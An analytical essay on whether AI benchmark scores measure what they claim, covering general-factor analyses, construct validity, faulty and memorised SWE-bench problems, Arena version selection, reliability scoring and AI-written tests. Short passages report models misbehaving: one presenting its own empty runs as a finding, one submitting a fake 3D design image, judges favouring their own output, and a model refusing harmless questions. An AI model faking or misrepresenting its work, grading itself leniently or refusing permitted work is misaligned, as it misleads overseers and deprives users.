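Krakauer analysed the scores of 19 models on five well-known tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. The first factor accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with typically 40–60% when people take mental tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a general factor, across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a University of Oxford thesis, analysed 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. One factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common.

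Most earlier work also supports a single general factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found that this factor explained 65.6% of the variance in scores across 12 tests. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports 75% for eight tests in Danish. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also supports a single factor, with some extra links between tests of similar content. The exception is *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), which identifies reasoning, comprehension and language modelling as separate abilities, but it covers only 29 models.

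Krakauer argues that the general factor has been weakening as companies specialise. On the same five tests, its share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% for those released in the next six months. But each figure comes from only seven models. In Krakauer's simulations with samples that small, five unrelated tests produced a first factor above 58% one time in twenty, so a change of 15 points could easily be noise. Saturation could also have lowered the share, because when most models score close to the ceiling, much of the remaining difference between them is luck, which doesn't carry over from one test to another. The figure for the most recent period is lower still, at 64%, but it rests on four models and four tests, too few for any statistical check.

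Krakauer also claims to have found trade-offs between abilities, but the correlations behind this claim are no evidence that getting better at one thing makes a model worse at another. After subtracting the general factor from the five tests, the 10 correlations between them averaged −0.24, and 7 were negative. Subtraction alone would produce almost exactly this average. The general factor is close to the average of the five scores, so the remainders add up to about zero, and a high remainder on one test means lower ones on others. When five equally variable remainders add up to zero, their average correlation must be −0.25.

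The positive correlations that remained are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and grade-school mathematics with writing short programs (0.53). These pairs suggest smaller groups of abilities beneath the general factor.

### Why scores move together

One explanation is that newer and larger models are better at nearly everything. In Krakauer's data, release date alone explains between 47% and 72% of the variation on each test, and removing that trend lowers the first factor's share from 90% to 77%. When Kearns controlled for model size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Release date and model size each explain some of the pattern, but far from all of it.

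Shared training priorities could explain much of the rest. Krakauer notes that models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that companies aim at the same known benchmarks. Suppose every company spends its training budget on mathematics, programming and science because the popular tests cover them. The company with the largest budget would probably lead in all three, and the scores would correlate even if the skills were largely unrelated.

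A correlation that comes from budgets lasts only as long as companies divide their budgets in similar ways, and it gives no reason to expect progress on work that nobody is training models to do.

Krakauer's data include a real example of the clock-reading column. When MMLU-Pro is added as a sixth test, the first factor's share falls from 90% to about 62%. In that comparison, MMLU-Pro scores had almost no correlation (0.04) with scores on the programming test HumanEval. Only nine models had scores on all six tests, so the drop may come partly from the change of models. Still, a 90% share on one small set of tests doesn't reliably predict what the next test will add.

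### Telling one ability from another

Psychologists have two standard checks on whether a group of tests measures a particular ability. Convergent validity means that scores on tests of the same ability correlate with each other. Discriminant validity means that those scores correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of something else. If two mathematics tests correlate at 0.8, that is good evidence of convergent validity. But if each also correlates at 0.8 with a history quiz, these correlations are no evidence that the two tests measure mathematics in particular.

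Tests of the same ability should correlate strongly, and tests of different abilities should correlate weakly. Many AI benchmarks meet the first condition more easily than the second. In Krakauer's data, the reasoning puzzles in BIG-Bench Hard correlate at 0.96 with both MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, and grade-school mathematics. Kearns found more varied correlations between tasks within BIG-Bench Hard. Two tasks that involve looking up facts about listed objects correlate at 0.93, while a sports task and a puzzle about who is lying correlate at 0.11.

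Kearns suspected that the dominant factor in earlier studies was mostly model size in disguise, and built a model to separate the two:

$$\text{rescaled score} = L\,(w \ln n + \varepsilon) + e$$

Here *n* is the number of parameters (adjustable values) in an AI model, *w* describes how much each ability grows with size, and ε is the part of an ability that size doesn't explain. *L* describes how much each task depends on each ability, and *e* covers quirks of the task, such as confusing wording. The rescaling corrects for guessing and, like the Epoch Capabilities Index, gives more weight to gains near the top and bottom of the scale.

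With this model, the dominant factor, which had accounted for 72% of the shared variation, gave way to three main factors with 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion caused by size. But when Kearns rescaled the scores and left size out of the model, the split was almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the rescaling broke up the dominant factor, and accounting for size made little difference. Since the number of abilities can change with the way percentages are rescaled, it should not be treated as a discovery about AI.

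Prediction is a better test. Kearns removed each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. He then used the weakest 80% of scores on the removed task to learn how it related to those abilities, and predicted the strongest 20%.

| Method | Average squared error on the strongest 20% |
|---|---|
| Model size alone | 3.56 |
| Principal components, an earlier method | 1.47 |
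| Kearns's model | 1.16 |

Kearns's model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error isn't statistically significant, and a single task accounts for about 70% of it. More importantly, both methods had less than half the error of predictions from size alone, so scores on some tasks do help to predict scores on others.

That supports the idea that a few tests can stand in for many, but only for similar tests. All 19 tasks are multiple-choice puzzles from one collection. Many of the 4,395 models are probably also closely related. Ilić and Gignac cut an earlier version of the same leaderboard from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates. Predicting a model's score on one puzzle from its scores on 18 others is much easier than predicting how well an agent will handle an insurance claim.

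### People and models find different things hard

A single scale fails more obviously when it has to include people. Most people do very well on the ARC-AGI puzzles, but skilled generalists score 22% on GPQA Diamond, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Many models have shown the opposite pattern, doing better on GPQA Diamond than on ARC-AGI. A single scale has to rank one test as harder for everyone, so it can't fit both the people's scores and the models' scores.

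In August 2026, researchers therefore extended the Epoch Capabilities Index from one number per model to four, and put groups of people on the same scales. Their formula resembles the original index, which uses item response theory, but adds up four abilities:

$$\text{expected score} = g + (1-g)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 + a_3\theta_3 + a_4\theta_4 - d)}}$$

The four values of θ are the abilities of a person or model, and each *a* is how much the benchmark depends on one of those abilities. *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *g* is the score from guessing. The formula adds the abilities, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

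| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, chemistry and biology questions | Above every group, including committees of experts |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
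| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other old tests | Unknown, because nobody has run these tests on the leading models |

The best model scored 81% on one of the benchmarks, while chemistry experts scored only 43%. This scientific result is less impressive than it looks because the questions cover a whole field, so they test broad recall more than research ability.

The four-axis version predicted scores that weren't used to fit it far better than a one-axis version did. This is good evidence that one number is too few when people are included, but not that four is the right number. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, about six for each group of people or model. Repeated runs produced different sets of axes until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that new models usually improve on older ones from the same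 family. Even then, four of the ten runs placed people differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person in fluid intelligence.

The researchers expected models' fluid intelligence to match that of domain experts by spring 2027 and surpass that of top performers by mid-2028. Models have since nearly solved ARC-AGI-2, so this forecast already looks too slow, and the fluid intelligence axis will need new puzzles to keep measuring progress.

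Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar mismatch within single tests. In one working-memory test, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and has to avoid reopening boxes already known to be empty. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had the full record, yet several scored close to zero on the hard version with pictures. GPT-5 scored 0.63 in one picture version and 0.99 when the same information also appeared as text.

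The researchers conclude that models struggle to use information they already have, though misreading the pictures could cause many of the same errors. Either way, a low score on this test means something different for a model than for a person. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may no longer have this weakness.

### Lists of abilities from psychology

Another approach is to start with a list of abilities and look for tests of each one. This can reveal untested abilities, which no analysis of existing scores could find.

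*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists ten abilities. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions such as planning, and metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The researchers propose testing AI systems and a representative sample of adults on the same private tasks, then reporting what percentage of the people each system beats on each ability.

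In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) see large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They don't support this with a count of existing tests, but the list is plausible. ARC-AGI-3, whose players have to discover the rules, fills part of the gap in learning. Burnell and Kelly also announced a public contest to build more of the missing tests.

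*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores models on ten abilities taken from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used map of human abilities based on a century of factor analysis. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and GPT-4 received 27% and GPT-5 57%. The paper doesn't say which abilities lack tests, but one result shows how ordinary tests can miss a weakness. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, such as what a user said yesterday. Rereading a long record of the conversation can hide this problem in a benchmark task that fits into one session, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it won't work for projects that last for weeks.

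The ratings depend on how each ability is tested. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation. The paper's example of an adaptation test is sorting cards by a hidden rule that changes. Haznitrama and colleagues used a version of this test, and models came closer to human performance on it than on any other test in their study.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates test questions on 18 scales, which cover abilities, areas of knowledge and other sources of difficulty, such as how unusual a question is. A language model rates how demanding each question is on each scale, from 0 to 5 or more. In one famous puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out that Sally will look in the basket might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

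Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and found two common faults. Many benchmarks lack questions at some levels of the ability they are meant to measure, so they can't show where a model's limit is. Many also require other abilities, so a model can fail a reasoning test because it doesn't know a fact. An ability can therefore be poorly tested even if dozens of benchmarks are meant to measure it.

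The lists differ in which abilities they include. Working memory and speed make up a fifth of the score in *A Definition of AGI*, but Zhou and colleagues don't consider working memory or processing speed very useful for understanding AI. Burnell and colleagues keep speed separate from their ten abilities, and accept that AI systems may have abilities that people lack. Kearns goes further and warns against using human categories at all. That seems too strict when the aim is to find gaps, since a list can help with that without describing how models work inside. Two of the lists happen to have ten abilities, but that doesn't make ten the correct number.

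### Can any test represent everything?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no list of abilities to test could be complete. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything. He walks through rooms with arbitrary themes, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

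Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark is always a limited collection, which particular people put together from the material they had. An opinion poll can represent a country because pollsters can define the population and sample from it. Nobody has a list of all possible tasks, so nobody can draw a fair sample of them or work out how far a benchmark is from being one. Raji and colleagues conclude that researchers should use benchmarks for specific, clearly defined tasks and stop presenting them as measures of general ability.

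This is a strong argument against averaging a few popular tests and calling the result general intelligence. A high correlation between those tests doesn't refute it, because the correlation doesn't show how systems perform on abilities that none of the tests cover.

The best approach is to predict results on new tasks rather than try to represent every task. Zhou and colleagues designed their scales to do this. Suppose a model has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a new question requires levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because its second ability is two levels too low. Making this prediction requires a rating of the new question, but not a sample of all possible questions. In experiments with 15 language models, predictions based on all the demand ratings were more accurate than those from methods that learn directly from the text of questions, especially for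 tasks and benchmarks that were new to the predictor.

This doesn't fully refute Raji and colleagues, because the "new" tasks still came from existing benchmarks and the scales leave out abilities, such as hearing, that didn't apply to the models. But it makes the claim of broad coverage testable. If a model keeps getting questions wrong that its profile suggests it should get right, the scales are probably missing an ability. Checking for this requires tasks from outside the benchmarks, including the kinds of work they neglect.

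## Whether a score means what it is taken to mean

The reliability of predictions about new tasks depends on old benchmark scores, which may not measure what the benchmarks' names suggest. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduce benchmarks and found that nearly half offer no evidence that their benchmarks measure what they are supposed to.

### What benchmark papers report

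The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search for benchmarks of language models left 2,189. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, then screened out papers that didn't fit, such as those about a model's speed or energy use. Twenty-nine experts checked the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each one, they recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, how its authors chose and scored the tasks, and what they claimed about the results.

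| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Define the ability that the benchmark tests | 78.2% |
| Choose at least some tasks to cover a defined range | 55.2% |
| Offer evidence that the benchmark measures the ability | 53.4% |
| Compare the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Report uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions concern ideas that experts define in different ways, such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of the papers give a widely accepted definition of what they test.

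Many benchmarks use tasks from material that is easy to get, such as existing exams. AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that people can handle on paper. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how well the model calculates with larger numbers.

The shares are approximate. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is enough to show that far more papers define an ability than report a statistical test, but not to compare practices whose shares differ by a few percentage points. The review also covers only what authors wrote, and a benchmark can be valid even if its authors never argued that it was.

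Many of the tests that companies use to compare frontier models fall outside the review because they never appeared at these conferences. Epoch AI has begun checking benchmarks itself. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had verified one benchmark and found three flawed, but did not have enough information to judge four others.

Validity also depends on what someone claims a score shows. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, despite its faulty questions. They are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning, because its problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

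### Correct programs that fail

SWE-bench Verified began as an attempt to remove faulty questions. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 programming problems, and in August 2024 OpenAI published the 500 that passed. Eighteen months later, the company stopped reporting scores on it and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this was because of the models' limits or faults in the problems. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

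The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the program. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in a program about the kind of data it expects. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the instructions never mention that name, so a program that does the job but uses another name fails.

Other tests check for work nobody requested. In one case, a developer had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function at once. The instructions describe only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug but still failed the tests.

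The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that OpenAI selected because a model struggled with them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. If those 82 were impossible and the rest were sound, the ceiling would be about 84%, about 3 points above the best score at the time. The true ceiling is harder to estimate because models pass some of the faulty problems. The audit also wasn't designed to find tests that are too lenient, which seem to be common given the results of the stricter tests described earlier.

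These results also weaken the argument that most of the 51 problems that none of the ten best agents solved were hard rather than broken. That argument was based on estimates of how long the fixes would take, which don't show whether the tests would accept a correct fix.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice after its audit found many broken tasks there too. Developers wrote the tests in both benchmarks to check particular changes, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and had no reason to make the tests accept every other correct solution.

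### Answers that models have seen before

During the same audit, OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. One of them, from the web software Django, requires a setting called `edit_only` that the instructions don't explicitly mention. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had added a setting with that name in about version 4.1 or 4.2. It had evidently learned this from public information about the software.

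To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per problem to draw out details that a model could only have learned from its training data. A separate judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its questions.

All three models had memorized some of the problems. Given only a problem's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task and the exact fix. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced another fix from a short hint.

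This is strong evidence that the models had seen parts of the benchmark, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. The 31 nearly impossible problems give a rough idea of the possible effect. A model that solved all of them in one run would gain 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen over the previous six months. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by guessing well from the surrounding code, but memory could also have helped with ordinary problems, which this figure leaves out.

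Faulty questions make contamination more damaging. A capable programmer can pass a fair test without having seen it before, but may have no way to guess a function name that the test requires and the question doesn't mention. Once models can solve most of the fair problems, earning the remaining points depends increasingly on memory.

Memorization probably doesn't explain most of the progress in programming. Scores also rose quickly on SWE-Bench Pro, where OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

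Measuring how much a score is inflated requires new questions as difficult as the original ones. GPT-6 Astra's score on ExploitBench fell with newer flaws, but these may not have matched the older ones in difficulty.

### Choosing which version to enter

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has no fixed questions. Visitors type their own requests, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings similar to those used in chess. Arena has no answer key that could contain errors or that models could memorise, but developers can still gain an advantage by choosing which models to enter.

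In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that a few companies had privately tested many versions of a model and could choose to publish only the best result. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4.

Some of the benefit from testing many versions is luck. Suppose a company enters 27 equally good versions, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. On the chess scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons, a small advantage that can still change the order of closely matched models.

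Large companies also received more data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about 20% of the data, while 83 models with publicly available weights had together received about 30%. In their experiments, training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on similar requests. A company could therefore improve its model on the kinds of request that Arena's visitors make without improving it as much on others.

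Arena replied that private testing was open to all developers and helped them find the version that people preferred. It also disputed the paper's figures for publicly available models and objected that a simulation in the paper treated differences between versions as luck when some versions really are better.

Choosing the version of a model that people like most is ordinary product development. New votes after release should gradually remove any luck from its rating, but only if the company releases the version it tested. Meta's high-ranking Llama 4 entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model that people could download, so its rating was weak evidence about the downloadable model, however many people had voted.

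### One correct answer or sixteen

Even a fair test with fresh questions can mislead a user who needs a model to be right every time, such as a company that lets a model process invoices unsupervised.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this difference with 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers arranged the questions in 136 families of four. Questions in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout.

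Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without outside tools. The ordinary score is the share of answers that were correct. The stricter score estimates the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which means 16 correct answers out of 16:

$$\text{family score} = \prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

Here $c_j$ is the number of correct answers, out of six, to question *j*. The fraction is the chance that four answers picked at random from the six are all correct. Suppose a model gets three of the questions right every time and the fourth right five times out of six. It gets 23 of 24 answers right, or 96%. But the fraction for the fourth question is 5/15, so the model's family score is 33%.

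The five best models gave correct answers 96–98% of the time, but their family scores, a stricter measure, averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family score, at 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind it on ordinary accuracy and 29.4 points behind on the family score. About 4 of those 29.4 points came from Claude refusing to answer harmless questions.

The best models are still more dependable than their ordinary scores alone suggest. If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get 16 out of 16 only about 60% of the time. The actual figures are much higher because models tend to repeat their mistakes on the same questions. When a model fails a family of four questions, it usually misses only one of them. In one family, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on the same version of a spatial puzzle and few on the other versions.

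About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting objects. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the tested models, classified the errors, but a second AI judge found almost the same share. The figure covers all 18 models, and the top five account for only about 9% of the failures, so it mostly reflects the weaknesses of less capable models. However, most of the leading models also had lower family scores on vision than on mathematics.

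Longer reasoning helps much less with these errors. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its family score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision. Further reasoning may not help a model that has misread the picture.

The exam doesn't show how dependable models are on easy tasks in general, because it includes only questions that at least one model in a test panel had made a mistake on. Most of the 18 models came out later, so they may not have shared those weaknesses, but the questions still came from areas where models were known to struggle.

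The exam also doesn't show that the best models are less dependable than people. Four people tried one question from each family, using only pen and paper or a blank scratchpad, and got 91% right. The top models were more accurate than that, even though the researchers had dropped any question that more than one person got wrong. If people's mistakes were random, a person would get all four questions in a family right about 68% of the time on a single attempt. This is only a rough estimate because nobody tested people this way, but the leading models might well have scored higher.

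People did worst on mathematics and logic questions and best on image questions, while the models did the opposite. A manager who has learned to check for typical human mistakes could therefore miss the ones a model makes.

### Equal index scores, unequal work

Epoch AI tested a larger inference, from benchmark scores to the ability to do its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported the first round in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, AI data centre research and experiment design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee, and one attempt without help.

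The score is the share of checklist requirements that the work met, and 100% means that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. They were not necessarily two-thirds of the way to replacing anyone, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of responses so tightly that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

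The difference between newer models was much larger in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Still, none of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task. On the research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

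Epoch graded the work by hand, which is slow but hard to avoid. In Hong's study, models acting as judges preferred their own output to better work by people. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that GPT-5.5 submitted a fake image of a 3D design, and the only way to catch it was to open the project and inspect the shapes. An AI judge that can't use the design software reliably will miss such a fake.

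The 17-point gap is large, but the sample is small. If the difference between the two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference over 11 tasks, the number used in October, would have a margin of error of about 17 points. The gap would then be barely distinguishable from chance. The tasks also come from one research organisation with its own tastes, and a different employer might have preferred GPT-6.2 Astra's work.

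The choice of tasks also makes total failure more likely. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task before the October results because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably, and staff now partly automate that step. A test that drops tasks once models can do them will keep making models look unready, even as they take over more of the work. Total failure on the remaining tasks therefore doesn't mean that AI can do none of Epoch's work.

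Even so, the gap is probably not just noise. Fable 5.2 was also well ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index, which uses different tasks and judges, though that comparison involves an older OpenAI model. Two models with equal index scores can evidently differ a good deal in how useful they are for a particular kind of work.

### Whether rankings survive when scores do not

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine. He considers them badly broken but fixable, and has studied how they drove progress anyway. Part of his answer is that researchers mainly need to know which of two methods is better. A benchmark can rank the two correctly even if every score on it is too high.

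The best-known evidence comes from ImageNet. Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for it by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed, so years of competition on one test had not led researchers to prefer the wrong methods.

*Humanity's First Exam* shows a similar pattern. The lowest score among the 18 models falls from 69% on ordinary accuracy to 19% on the family score, yet the ranking changes by only two swaps between adjacent models. This is weaker evidence than the ImageNet result because both scores come from the same answers.

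Rankings of language models are less reliable than ImageNet rankings. Researchers competing on ImageNet generally trained their models on the same images, whereas AI companies choose their own training data and mostly keep it secret. If one company's data contains more of a test than another's, contamination raises their models' scores by different amounts and can reverse the models' order. Faulty questions can also reverse the order. Correcting GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from near the bottom of a ranking to near the top.

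Hardt's defence therefore works best for large differences. A model that is 30 points ahead on a reasonable test is very likely better at that kind of task, even if both scores are inflated. A lead of two points may reflect a few bad questions or a lucky choice of version. Safety decisions are harder still, because a developer needs to know whether a model can carry out a dangerous task, which even a correct ranking of models doesn't show.

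## What extends the life and reach of tests

Most remedies fix only one fault in a test. Keeping questions private has shown no clear benefit so far, and graded scoring helps only where there is something to measure beyond whether a system passes. Test designers have therefore mostly tried changing the questions.

### Fresh questions

*Dynabench* (2021) introduced an early alternative to the fixed test, a website where people wrote questions to trip up a current model. The site collected the questions that models got wrong, to keep tests hard. This leaves more room for scores to rise, but collecting the questions gets slower as models improve. In the later rounds of one project that used this approach, fewer than one in ten attempts by crowd workers produced a confirmed error. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) adds that the questions depend on which models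 the writers were trying to fool and can overemphasise rare cases.

"Live" benchmarks instead draw on material that didn't exist when developers trained the models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes MathArena, a site that tests models on research mathematics. Its team writes a new edition of the ArXivMath test each month and retires it after three months. An AI model reads the abstracts of recent papers and rejects about 95% of them. It turns results from the remaining papers into questions with one exact answer and checks each question against its paper. A person then reviews the questions. Each edition costs about $100 in model use and takes one day of human work.

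Fresh questions protect against contamination, but they aren't necessarily harder. The researchers changed their method in August 2026 because models had improved so much, and 25 of that month's 57 questions came from papers that had settled an open problem. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol still scored 90.4% on the October edition. Models have more room to improve on MathArena's ArXivLean, where they must write proofs that a computer can check. The best score on it is 47.2%.

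BrokenArXiv, another of the site's tests, adds coverage by prompting models to prove claims that recent papers have refuted. A response earns full marks for identifying the claim as false, two-thirds for acknowledging a failure to prove it, and nothing for a bogus proof. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8% in October, well below the 67% or so it would have earned by acknowledging failure every time.

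The evidence on how much contamination these tests avoid is mixed. Dekoninck and colleagues report that a model's scores are nearly always consistent between editions from before and after its release. *LiveClin* (2026), a medical benchmark, found that models did significantly worse on new cases than on older data, though the new cases may have been harder. *LiveK12Bench* (2026) compares school exam papers from June 2025 and March 2026, matched by subject and format, but one year's papers can still be harder than another's. A better check would include models trained before either date. If their scores fell as much as those of newer models, the later papers would be harder. A larger fall among the newer models would point to contamination.

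### Joining one version to the next

When a test's questions change, its earlier and later scores are no longer directly comparable, as with Artificial Analysis' index. Dekoninck and colleagues list ArXivMath scores in which the same five models averaged 74.8% in August and 67.4% in October.

One solution is to keep some questions in both versions. LiveBench replaces about a sixth of its questions each month, according to Bowyer and colleagues. Suppose a test has 600 questions and keeps 500 of them:

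| | 500 shared questions | 100 new questions | Whole new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | not tested | unknown |
| New model | 70% | 46% | 66% |

If the old model also scored 60% on the whole old version, comparing the overall scores would suggest a gain of 6 points, but the gain on the shared questions is 10. The new model scores 24 points lower on the new questions than on the shared ones, which suggests that the new questions are harder.

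LiveBench gradually replaces all its questions over about six months, so comparing scores a year apart requires a chain of links between versions that share questions. If each monthly link has an independent standard error of 1 point, twelve links have a combined error of about 3.5 points. The shared questions are also the oldest, which newer models are most likely to have seen in training, so contamination could make progress look faster than it is.

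Running the same models on both versions avoids relying on old questions. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, did this after repairing 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. One task had a hidden requirement to leave a database file unchanged byte for byte, which its instructions never mentioned. The researchers ran 19 agents on the old and new versions and fitted a line to the scores:

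$$\text{score on version 2.1} = 2.1 + 1.04 \times \text{score on version 2.0}$$

An agent that scored 60% on the old version should score about 64.5% on the new one. Without this adjustment, joining the two series would make 4.5 points of repairs look like progress. The ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958, but Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, scored more than 7 points above its predicted score and climbed three places. The adjustment is good enough for a long-term trend, but comparing agents with similar scores requires running both on the same version.

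An unchanged test can also give inconsistent results over time. Twelve of the 28 faulty tasks had broken since release because outside software, websites and other resources had changed.

MathArena links its editions with item response theory, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that o4-mini, the best model in May 2025, would score 17.6% on the current tests, compared with 80.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Some of that difference may come from a rule change in August 2026, when ArXivMath began allowing models to use tools such as Python.

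### Generated and interactive tasks

Tests built from real tasks can run out of new material. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) points out that the supply of real programming tasks depends on how fast people write software and on the cost of preparing and checking each task. Its method learns from past bug fixes and generates new tasks like them. A generator can supply many unseen questions, but it adds headroom only if it can make them harder. It also covers only the kinds of work it was designed to imitate.

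Developers can also use a generator to train models. Dekoninck and colleagues used their own question-writing process to produce almost 6,000 questions with solutions from older papers. Training a small model on answers to these questions raised its score by 2.8 points on ArXivMath and by 10.6 points on a true-or-false version of BrokenArXiv. The model may have learned some mathematics, the style of the test, or both. Keeping the generator secret makes such training harder, but then outsiders can't use it to produce fresh questions. In that case, *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) recommends warning readers that the test will degrade and naming a date after which scores are no longer comparable.

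Interactive tasks add coverage by testing how a model explores and learns, but they don't necessarily last longer. Scores on the games in ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months when models could use their own memory features.

### When AI writes and marks the test

AI can make tests much cheaper to produce. *LiveClin* reports that AI and people working together wrote harder questions than people alone, at lower cost. The risk is that a test written with a model's help will favour that model.

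*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied this mainly in machine translation. Models wrote the texts to translate and graded the translations. Each step favoured the model that did it, and together they led each model to rank itself first. Using more varied texts reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

AI judges can favour their own responses even when they follow a detailed marking scheme. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on criteria that a program could check, so their mistakes could be identified. When a response failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if the response was their own. For example, a judge that wrongly passed 10% of other models' failures might wrongly pass more than 15% of its own. On a medical test with more subjective criteria,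 the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. Using several judges reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

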